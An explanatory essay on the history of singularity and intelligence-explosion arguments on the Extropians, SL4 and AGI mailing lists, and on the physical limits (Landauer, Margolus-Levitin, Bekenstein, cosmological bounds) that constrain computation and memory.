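# Singularity arguments in the early AGI community and the physical and informational limits on them

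## What the singularity argument claims, and who debated it

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machines drive progress so fast that people cannot foresee where it leads. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which a machine repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself. From the 1990s on, programmers, scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers debated the idea on three internet mailing lists: the Extropians list, SL4 and the AGI list. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the range of intellectual work people do.) Some asked whether the universe holds enough matter, energy and information to allow a singularity. The answer depends on what "singularity" means, and list members used the word for at least three different claims.

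### Good's argument and Vinge's

The core argument is older than the lists. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, sketched it in a 1959 report. Once a machine is good enough, wrote Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, people can set it to designing a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The version that later writers quote came six years afterwards, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out as premises, it runs:

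1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and so on.

The argument concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. That conclusion needs the fourth step, which Good never spelled out. The third step also relies on an unstated assumption, that the people who built the first ultraintelligent machine had not already come close to the best possible design. If they hadn't, a better designer should be able to improve on their machine. The premises don't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and most of the later debate was about those two questions.

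Good thought the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early. He believed it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain.

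Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can simulate possible solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would open a similar gap.

Good's conclusion was about machines, while Vinge's was about the people trying to forecast them. Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". The word came from the mathematician John von Neumann, through a colleague's recollection of a conversation about accelerating technology. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. In Vinge's account, science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, were the first to run into this "opaque wall across the future".

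An observer can reason about a human-like mind running a million times faster as a person with a great deal of time. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought prediction would fail only with "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years would probably still reach no human insight. Two decades later, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. The distinction matters because the arithmetic that made the singularity look inevitable to some list members was about speed.

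### Three kinds of growth

Let x be the level of some capability, such as computing speed, and let k be a constant. Linear growth follows dx/dt = k, so x rises by the same amount every year. Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx, so x grows faster as it gets larger, but its doubling time stays fixed. Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx², so the doubling time shrinks as x grows.

Only the last reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord supplies a test that covers all three cases. A small gain dx takes a time of dx divided by the current speed of growth, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, so one can add up those times from the starting level x₀ all the way to infinity and see whether the total is finite. With linear growth each extra unit costs the same time, forever, and the total is infinite. With exponential growth each doubling costs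 the same time, and infinitely many doublings again take infinitely long. With hyperbolic growth, going from x to 2x takes a time of 1/(2kx). Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series adds up to 1/(kx₀). The solution shows the same thing:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), and the curve rises to infinity as it approaches that time. The three curves below all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

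| Years | Linear (k = 0.5) | Exponential (k ≈ 0.35) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

A steep exponential is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, though popular accounts often treat it as one. It also has no special date, because an exponential curve looks the same at every point once one rescales the vertical axis.

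Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, if dx/dt = x log x, the exponent itself grows exponentially, but x is finite at every finite date. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, famous for dated forecasts of machine intelligence, preferred this form because it avoids the vertical asymptote. So Kurzweil did not expect a mathematical singularity, although he is one of the people most closely associated with the word.

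### The infinity point and the doubling series

The first worked derivation seems to be Ray Solomonoff's. Solomonoff had trained in physics and helped to found the mathematical theory of machine learning, and *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, from 1985, asks what happens once machines can do computer science. In that essay Solomonoff (1985) let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with today's community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

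dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In words: money buys researchers at the going price, and the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so for any positive R, c goes to infinity at a finite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". At R = 0.1, a spending rate that would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity each year at constant prices, the infinity point is about 11 years away. Spending a tenth as much delays it only to about 21 years, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the budget.

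Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. Solomonoff instead forecast dramatic but finite growth, by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years.

Eleven years later the same idea reached the Extropians in a starker form. In November 1996 Hanson, an economist whose first name is Robin, had written that nobody knew whether smarter beings could improve themselves faster, because the task of getting smarter might itself get harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, answered in the thread *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* with a few lines of arithmetic. Computing power doubles every two years. Suppose the researchers who achieve this are themselves computers. Then it doubles every two *subjective* years, and each doubling halves the calendar time that a subjective year takes. The first doubling needs two years,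 the next one year, the next six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each term covers half of the distance still left to 4, so the sum never passes it. Four years after computers match human researchers, computing power is infinite. These are exactly the points on the hyperbolic curve in the table. (Ord credits the 2, 1, ½ series to Solomonoff. The 1985 essay does have the principle, but with a four-year doubling time and differential equations in place of the series.)

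The sum is correct, but whether to believe the conclusion also depends on the model's unstated assumption that everything else speeds up along with thinking. After twenty doublings, the machines are about a million times faster and two minutes remain before the singularity. The next doubling must take one minute, and in that minute somebody must design, manufacture and install a new generation of hardware. Ord proves that, for any improvement that comes in steps, capability goes to infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of the steps add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite total. If steps have a fixed minimum length, even a microsecond, there is no singularity, however large the gain per step.

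The series also assumes away Hanson's worry. If each doubling takes d times as many subjective years as the last, the calendar time per doubling is multiplied by d/2 at each step, and the sum stays finite only while d is below 2. At d = 2 growth is an ordinary exponential, and above that progress slows down. Yudkowsky claimed that "recursive Moore's Law" could outpace any task however its difficulty scaled, but fixing each doubling at two subjective years assumes that the difficulty doesn't increase. Hanson (1996) replied on 17 November that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the doubling needed a more detailed argument. A day later Eugene Leitl (1996), another regular on the list, denied that computers were still doubling on schedule, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Leitl also objected to the word "singularity", arguing that the technological singularity was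 different from a mathematical one and was a fuzzy picture of a future different enough to be unpredictable.

### One word, three claims

By the end of 1996, then, three claims were in circulation under one name.

The strictest is infinite progress in finite time. A single finite ceiling anywhere, on memory or speed or energy, is enough to refute it.

"Intelligence explosion" here means very fast progress, in which each generation of machines designs a better one and capability rises a long way in a short time. A limit on capability rules this out only if the limit is low. If it is a trillion times above the human level, an explosion can continue for a long while before reaching it.

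The remaining claim, Vinge's, is that nobody can predict what comes after the singularity. It is about knowledge and is independent of the other two, since slow change could be incomprehensible and fast change could follow a formula. It is also in some tension with the claim of infinite growth, because summing a series to show that growth becomes infinite in four years is a very precise prediction.

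People kept confusing the different meanings of "singularity" for a long time. In *everything-list and the Singularity* (Dai, 2010), a thread Wei Dai opened on another mailing list, a newcomer argued at length against a runaway of self-improving search. When told about minds running at a million times human speed, the newcomer realized that "runaway" could mean a large acceleration and agreed that this was possible. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, dealt with the problem by defending only the intelligence explosion and telling readers at the outset that "singularity" carried other claims they would not defend.

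### The 1998 argument over what Vinge meant

In September 1998, Hanson tried to settle the meaning of "singularity" by getting the Extropians to discuss a single version, Vinge's, with Vinge taking part. A selection of fifteen posts from that exchange survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, challenged the claim that posthuman behaviour would be unpredictable. The standard analogy held that posthumans will be to people as people are to insects, but Finney observed that insects do model people in a crude way. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is a decent prediction at a butterfly's level of detail. People might likewise foresee some coarse features of posthuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

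Hanson questioned whether progress depends on how fast the processors run, since it had accelerated for a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same rate, and a century of faster computers had done little to growth. Finney suggested that machines might matter little until their total computing power rivalled that of all human brains, and a great deal afterwards. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and calculated that the economy would then double about every two years. That would be extremely fast by any historical standard, but Hanson was not sure it was fast enough for what Vinge had described.

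Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence looked achievable within some years and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. Vinge left the speed open, saying there might be a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" or no singularity at all. Asked to bet, Vinge put a very hard takeoff first, and second the case in which nothing happens because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle", complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans, and that the dramatic opinions about timing and speed were not part of the concept and went undefended.

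Others stretched the word's meaning further. Damien Sullivan argued that firms and markets already do things no single mind can grasp, so in one sense the singularity had already happened. Sullivan also accepted that computers help design better computers, but did not see why the loop should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Michael Lorrey thought of the singularity as a horizon, which recedes as the observer advances. Vinge disliked that comparison because it assumes the observer stays the same person throughout, and one would hardly describe a four-cell embryo's growth into a child as the embryo approaching its horizon.

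Hanson then turned to the doubling series, which Yudkowsky had by now worked into an essay. He objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 with no matching change in how quickly hardware improved, and that few people would expect twice as many chip researchers next year to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the series was an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it", and that it was not even plausible as a scenario, because nothing justified the endless run of doublings. He therefore did not hold the infinite claim, although his derivation of it was the best known on the list. The claim he did hold was arguably bolder in practice. He thought that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, given computing power equal to a human brain, could produce a transhuman machine within five years, and that the singularity would follow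 between an hour and a year later.

Even in 1998, the strict sense of "singularity" had few real defenders. People kept debating it because it was the only version precise enough to check. It was also the natural target once list members began to ask what a finite universe permits, as they did in a 1997 Extropians thread on constraints.

### The three lists and the AGI conferences

The Extropians list came first, starting in 1991 as the forum of the Extropy Institute. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell founded the institute to promote using technology to overcome human limits. The list's members wrote about life extension, nanotechnology, digital cash and uploading (copying a mind into a computer) as well as AI. Regulars included Hanson, Finney, Yudkowsky, Leitl and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg.

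Yudkowsky started SL4 around 2000 for people who wanted to skip the introductory arguments. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Members mainly discussed self-improving AI and how to make it safe. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI companies, posted there often and within a few years had started the AGI list for people trying to build such systems. They discussed architectures, learning algorithms and hardware budgets. Regulars included the AI researchers Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore and the programmer Matt Mahoney, who worked on data compression. Many people posted to two or all three of the lists, so arguments that began on one often continued on another.

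The debate also began to move from the AGI list into formal meetings. In May 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein organised a workshop on artificial general intelligence that brought together list veterans such as Yudkowsky and academic and industrial researchers, including Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM. Goertzel (2007) called it probably the first large-scale collision between the two groups and was struck by how little they differed, since many of the academics cared more about superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. By his account, mainstream AI conferences had held no sessions on the subject five years earlier, and even when he wrote, perhaps 50 out of 2,000 attendees wanted to discuss it. The first full AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and it became an annual event.

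## What physics allows a computer to store and do

People arguing on the lists about a finite universe kept citing the same few physical limits. Matt Mahoney used them to argue that a singularity cannot happen, and Anders Sandberg used them to sketch planet-sized computers. The limits are easy to confuse, since some concern the heat a computer gives off and others its speed or memory. Physicists have also established some of them more firmly than others.

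### What it costs to erase a bit

In 1949 John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation in a computer must give off some minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, corrected this in 1961 by showing that only operations that destroy information must do so.

Suppose a computer stores a bit as a particle in the left or right half of a box. To erase the bit, it must put the particle in the left half, wherever the particle was before. Two possible starting states then end as one. But the laws of mechanics can run backwards, so different starting states always lead to different final states. The difference between left and right must survive somewhere, and if it is no longer in the memory it is in the motion of the surrounding molecules. This adds at least k ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings. (Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, and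 k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.) At temperature T, that much entropy means at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary chips constantly erase information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and returns one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs.

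The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and experiments support it. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues stored one bit by using a laser to hold a tiny glass bead in one of two positions, then erased the bit and measured the heat released. As they erased more slowly, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. On Earth, cooling the computer saves no energy overall, because pumping the heat back up to room temperature would use all the energy saved, even with a perfect refrigerator.

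### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing information. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and returns three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. The gate loses no information, because applying it again restores the inputs.

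Reversible gates leave behind unwanted intermediate results, and erasing these would dissipate the energy the gates were meant to save. Bennett's solution was for the computer to record every step, copy the final answer into blank memory, and then run the computation in reverse. This returns the record to its blank state without erasing anything. Landauer's limit therefore caps the number of erasures per joule, but not the amount of computation.

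The record that makes a computation reversible takes up memory, and *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives an example in which it takes up exponentially more than the original program needed. Later designs clear the record in stages and recompute parts of it when necessary, which saves memory but takes more time.

Circuits that recover their energy are also slow, because they have to switch gradually. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing them, reports that the energy wasted per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a circuit running at a tenth of the speed wastes about a tenth of the energy on each operation. If a gate in such a circuit erases a bit, it dissipates the full energy of switching the gate, which is far above kT ln 2.

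Errors are a more basic obstacle. A computer that corrects its errors has to get rid of the information about which errors occurred. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) explain in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that if each step fails with a small probability ε, it adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of disorder. The computer must eventually erase these bits, which takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. The total energy grows with the length of the computation, however small ε is, but with one error in 10¹⁵ steps, it is about 20 trillion times lower than the energy needed to erase one bit at every step.

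### How far today's chips are from the limit

For comparison, according to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its current-generation Rubin AI processors would perform 7 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP, each one addition or multiplication) a second at 8-bit precision. That is 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP.

Comparing this with Landauer's limit requires an estimate of how many bits a FLOP erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates about ten. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so the operation loses eight bits, and the paper adds a little for intermediate steps. At ten bits per FLOP, the limit is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, which is about five million times, or 6.7 orders of magnitude, above the Rubin data centre's efficiency. The paper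 found a gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude, using a round 10¹³ FLOP per joule for the chips of early 2025.

The figure of ten erasures per FLOP is a guess about an ideal machine. Real multipliers contain hundreds of gates, most of which lose information, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that FLOP and bit operations are not strictly comparable. If a FLOP had to erase 1,000 bits, the gap would be only a factor of about 50,000. Comparing single transistors with the Landauer limit avoids this problem. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy of one operation in a 5-nanometre transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, roughly 35,000 times the limit. For modern logic gates, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of a thousand to a million times the limit.

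Computers use much of their energy to move data. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives a figure of 1.3 picojoules (1 picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules) for a 32-bit operation on a 7-nanometre chip, and about 1,300 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip. Better transistors would not reduce most of the energy used to move data.

Conventional chips will probably reach a limit of their own long before Landauer's. Epoch AI's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (2023) estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. Its central estimates were about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16-bit, which are about 360 and 180 times the efficiency given by NVIDIA's figures for the same precisions. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026)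 cites a nearer limit of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, but this cannot apply at every precision because Rubin's 4-bit operations take only about 70.

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware has been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, chips would reach the CMOS ceiling in 15 to 18 years and close the five-million-fold gap in about 46 years.

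Other technologies might go further. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) describes superconducting circuits that would dissipate only about seven times the Landauer limit across a chip, not counting refrigeration. Reversible chips are at an early stage. Ice River, a test chip from Vaire, recycled some of its energy and used about 30% less than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving is very small compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

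### How energy limits speed

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer loses. The energy it contains also imposes a limit, even if it loses none. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with little energy cannot change quickly.

The proof is short, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) sets it out in an appendix. Call the system's lowest possible energy zero and its average energy E. Its state is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, with probabilities pₙ. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

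S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The new state is perfectly distinguishable from the old one when S is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over all the energies gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S

If S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, and the inequality becomes

t ≥ πħ/(2E)

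So the system can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinguishable states per second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) turned this into a limit on computers. He counted each change to a distinguishable state as one logical operation and calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The total is the same for one gate or a trillion, because a trillion gates sharing the energy would each run a trillion times more slowly.

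A laptop in 2000 managed about 10¹⁰ operations a second. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would take about 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop's speed, but he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long. Nearly all of a real computer's energy is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. To use that energy, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. It would also have to remove its errors as heat. Lloyd found that even with only one error in ten billion operations, this would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. At that rate, the laptop would use up the energy in its own mass in under a nanosecond.

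The Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, which is still discussed. It is usually given as mc²/h, where h is 2πħ, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. But Bremermann derived it from the uncertainty principle for energy and time, and according to Lloyd, critics objected that he had misinterpreted the principle. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, also describes the validity of his treatment as largely disputed.

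Lloyd's version also has a gap. The Margolus-Levitin bound is a theorem of quantum mechanics, but it limits how fast a system can change between fully distinguishable states, and Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a computer can do many operations per change. Jordan's example is a quantum computer whose clock is spread like a wave over many steps. As the wave moves, the computer carries out the whole program but passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is. The number of operations per second for a given energy therefore has no upper limit.

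The clock, however, needs more quantum bits as the program gets longer. Jordan concluded that deriving a speed limit requires further assumptions, such as how densely bits can fit into space and how fast signals travel. Those assumptions are reasonable, so there probably is some limit, but the figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ does not follow from energy alone. Reilly and Lloyd nevertheless restated the bound in its original form in 2025. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravitational effects lower the bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel computers and a billion for serial ones.

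### How size and energy limit memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, so its memory in bits is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd calculated this limit for a kilogram of matter in a litre by assuming that all of the matter had become radiation, and got 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

The Bekenstein bound applies to any kind of matter. Jacob Bekenstein, a physicist who worked on black holes, found it by a thought experiment. Black holes have entropy in proportion to their surface area. Lower a box of radius R and energy E to the edge of a black hole and drop it in. The box's entropy disappears from view, while the area of the hole grows by at least 8πGER/c⁴, where G is the gravitational constant. The hole's entropy then rises by at least 2πkRE/(ħc). If the box had contained more entropy than that, the total would have fallen and the second law would have failed. Dividing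 by k ln 2 gives the limit in bits:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

For one kilogram in a sphere of 10 cm radius, the Bekenstein bound is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The gravitational constant G cancels out of the formula, as *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) points out, although the argument for the bound was about black holes.

Lloyd's radiation in a litre is about a hundred billion times below this figure, and ordinary matter is a long way below the radiation. A one-kilogram black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound exactly, but it is so small that the bound is low. Lloyd's estimates for a kilogram in different forms were:

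| Form | Operations per second | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop in 2000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| Radiation filling one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The second row is probably the most useful, since quantum computers already store bits on single nuclei and atoms. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether one could be programmed. Correcting its errors looks physically intractable to Reilly and Lloyd, even for very small black holes, because the errors would produce more information than the hole can hold.

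The formula has a firmer basis than the thought experiment, but only in a restricted form. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) recount that Bekenstein never defined the formula's terms precisely, and that physicists argued over its validity until Horacio Casini proved an exact version within quantum field theory. Casini's version concerns how well measurements made only inside a region can distinguish a state from empty space. Hayden and Wang call the popular reading, that the bound caps all the information matter can carry, "folklore rather than established fact".

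Hayden and Wang tested that reading on a sender who can use all of space and a receiver confined to part of it. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but not for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource that is enough for some tasks, such as checking whether a state is the expected one. When they confined the sender too, the bound held for all three. A computer writes and reads its memory in the same place, so that memory should stay within the bound.

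If the energy is also unlimited, quantum field theory as it stands allows infinite information in a finite space, as *Qubit Field Theory* explains. But with enough energy the region collapses into a black hole, so the limit is the entropy of the largest black hole that fits inside. *Fundamental limits on information processing from black-hole thermodynamics* (Yurtsever, 2019) gives this as kc³A/(4ħG) for a surface of area A. For the 10 cm sphere, the limit is 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits, and the black hole would weigh as much as eleven Earths. No experiment has come close to testing this limit. It relies on thought experiments, and physicists still have no complete quantum theory of gravity to check them against.

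### The whole universe up to now

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd (2001) applied the same limits to everything within the observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us. The calculation ignores factors such as 2 and π and goes roughly as follows:

1. Matter has a density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, and the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Light has therefore crossed about 10²⁶ metres, which gives a volume of 10⁷⁸ cubic metres and an energy of 10⁶⁸ joules.
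2. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, that energy allows about 10¹⁰² operations a second.
3. Over the age of the universe, some 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, the total is about 10¹²⁰ operations.
4. For memory, suppose again that all the matter turns into radiation. The entropy of radiation grows as E^(3/4) V^(1/4), where V is the volume, and for a region the size of the observable universe this works out as the number of operations to the power ¾. The universe can therefore hold about 10⁹⁰ bits.

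Step 4 leaves out gravity, which can collapse matter into black holes. A black hole's information capacity grows as the square of its mass, while the capacity of radiation in a fixed volume grows more slowly than its energy. A black hole is therefore a poor memory at one kilogram and the best possible one at the mass of a universe. To include black holes, Lloyd used the holographic principle, a conjecture that the information in any region is at most about its surface area divided by the square of the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres). This raises the memory from 10⁹⁰ bits, a figure that uses only familiar physics, to about 10¹²⁰. Gravity only doubles the number of operations, which makes no difference at this precision. Lloyd warned that both gravitational figures are provisional until there is a quantum theory of gravity.

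Lloyd also checked whether the early universe could have performed infinitely many operations in a finite time, as a singularity in the strict sense requires. The energy of radiation in an expanding region and the permitted number of operations per second both rise without limit as the time since the Big Bang, t, approaches zero. But the energy grows only as 1/√t, so the total number of operations is finite. The total would be infinite only if the energy grew at least as fast as 1/t.

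All the computing in the universe so far can have taken at most 10¹²⁰ operations, and a quantum computer would need at least that many to simulate the universe's history. By Lloyd's generous estimate, all man-made computers together had performed about 10³¹ operations by 2001.

None of this limits what a future civilisation could compute. The total in Lloyd's formula grows as the square of the universe's age, because more time passes and more matter comes into view. To set a limit for a civilisation that starts computing now, one has to know how much energy it can ever collect and what it must use that energy for.

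### What an accelerating universe leaves for the future

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, attempted that calculation in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). Astronomers had found in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and Krauss and Starkman assumed that the cause is a constant energy of empty space. In that case, galaxies farther away than c/H, the speed of light divided by the expansion rate, recede faster than light, and nobody here can ever reach them or hear from them again.

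They imagined a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. A machine that leaves today can go halfway to the horizon and still get a signal back, so the civilisation can harvest an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe stretches the returning radiation, and only an eighth of the energy arrives. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

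The horizon also gives off faint radiation with a temperature of ħH/(2πk), about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Nothing can stay colder than that without a constant supply of energy. At that temperature, Landauer's limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules per bit. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole future of the civilisation. The result is close to Lloyd's number for the past, but it comes from different assumptions.

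Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show the arithmetic, but they seem to have started from a single bit, because 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take 599 years. Starting from the 10³¹ operations that Lloyd estimates computers had performed by 2001 would leave about 440 years. With steady doubling, a thousand times more energy would add only about 15 years.

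The limit relies on assumptions that nobody can test directly. The energy of empty space may not stay constant, and if the acceleration of the universe's expansion increases with time, the limit becomes much stricter. More importantly, Krauss and Starkman assume that processing each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, and a reversible computer would use far less. The Margolus-Levitin bound allows about 2 × 10¹⁰¹ operations a second with 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. A machine that lost none of that energy could pass 10¹²⁰ operations in around 200 billion years and continue computing.

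In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (1999) argued that any civilisation can recover only finite energy and information, whatever the shape or history of the universe. They accepted that computing with almost no heat output could, under certain assumptions, allow infinitely many computations on finite energy. But they doubted that living beings could use it, because a mind has to observe its surroundings and, with a finite memory, has to erase old memories to make room for new ones. Even a perfect reversible machine that never erased anything would eventually have to repeat itself if its memory was finite, because n bits have only 2ⁿ possible states.

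## The case that finite physics rules out a singularity

Opponents of the singularity used these limits to argue that no curve of technological progress can reach infinity by a finite date. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that starts expanding today can reach nothing more than t light years away within t years. That region contains a finite amount of energy, and by the Bekenstein bound, a region of finite size and energy can hold only finitely many bits. Any formula that predicts infinite memory on a particular date must therefore fail before that date, however well it fits earlier data. Infinitely fast processors would not help for long, since a machine with finite memory must eventually repeat itself.

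The argument assumes nothing about how intelligent the machines are. Sandberg's (1999) study of planet-sized computers, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, starts from the premise that physics constrains intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology".

Finite memory does not rule out everything a mathematician might call a singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also counts the case in which capability stays finite while its rate of increase becomes infinite. For example, the curve 1 − √(1 − t) never rises above 1 but is vertical at t = 1. Ruling out this case also requires a limit on how fast machines can change.

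### The Extropians thread of October 1997

Sandberg told the Extropians in September 1997 that technology as a whole would probably follow an S-shaped curve, because the laws of physics put a very high ceiling on it. The longer argument began on 12 October, after Dan Clemmensen, another list member, remarked that he used the word "singularity" only in deference to Vinge, since the simplest equations for the idea contain no mathematical singularity.

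In *Constraints on the "singularity"*, Ramez Naam (1997) accepted that a projection of computing power might show a vertical asymptote, but argued that real constraints could flatten the curve and thought people ignored this too often. Planck's constant seems to set a minimum size for engineering. The speed of light limits how fast a superhuman civilisation can spread and how fast signals can cross its "brain". Naam also suspected that swarms of molecular assemblers would behave chaotically, so designers could find out what a swarm would build only by trial and error. He asked the list where the curve would level off and how firm the constraints were.

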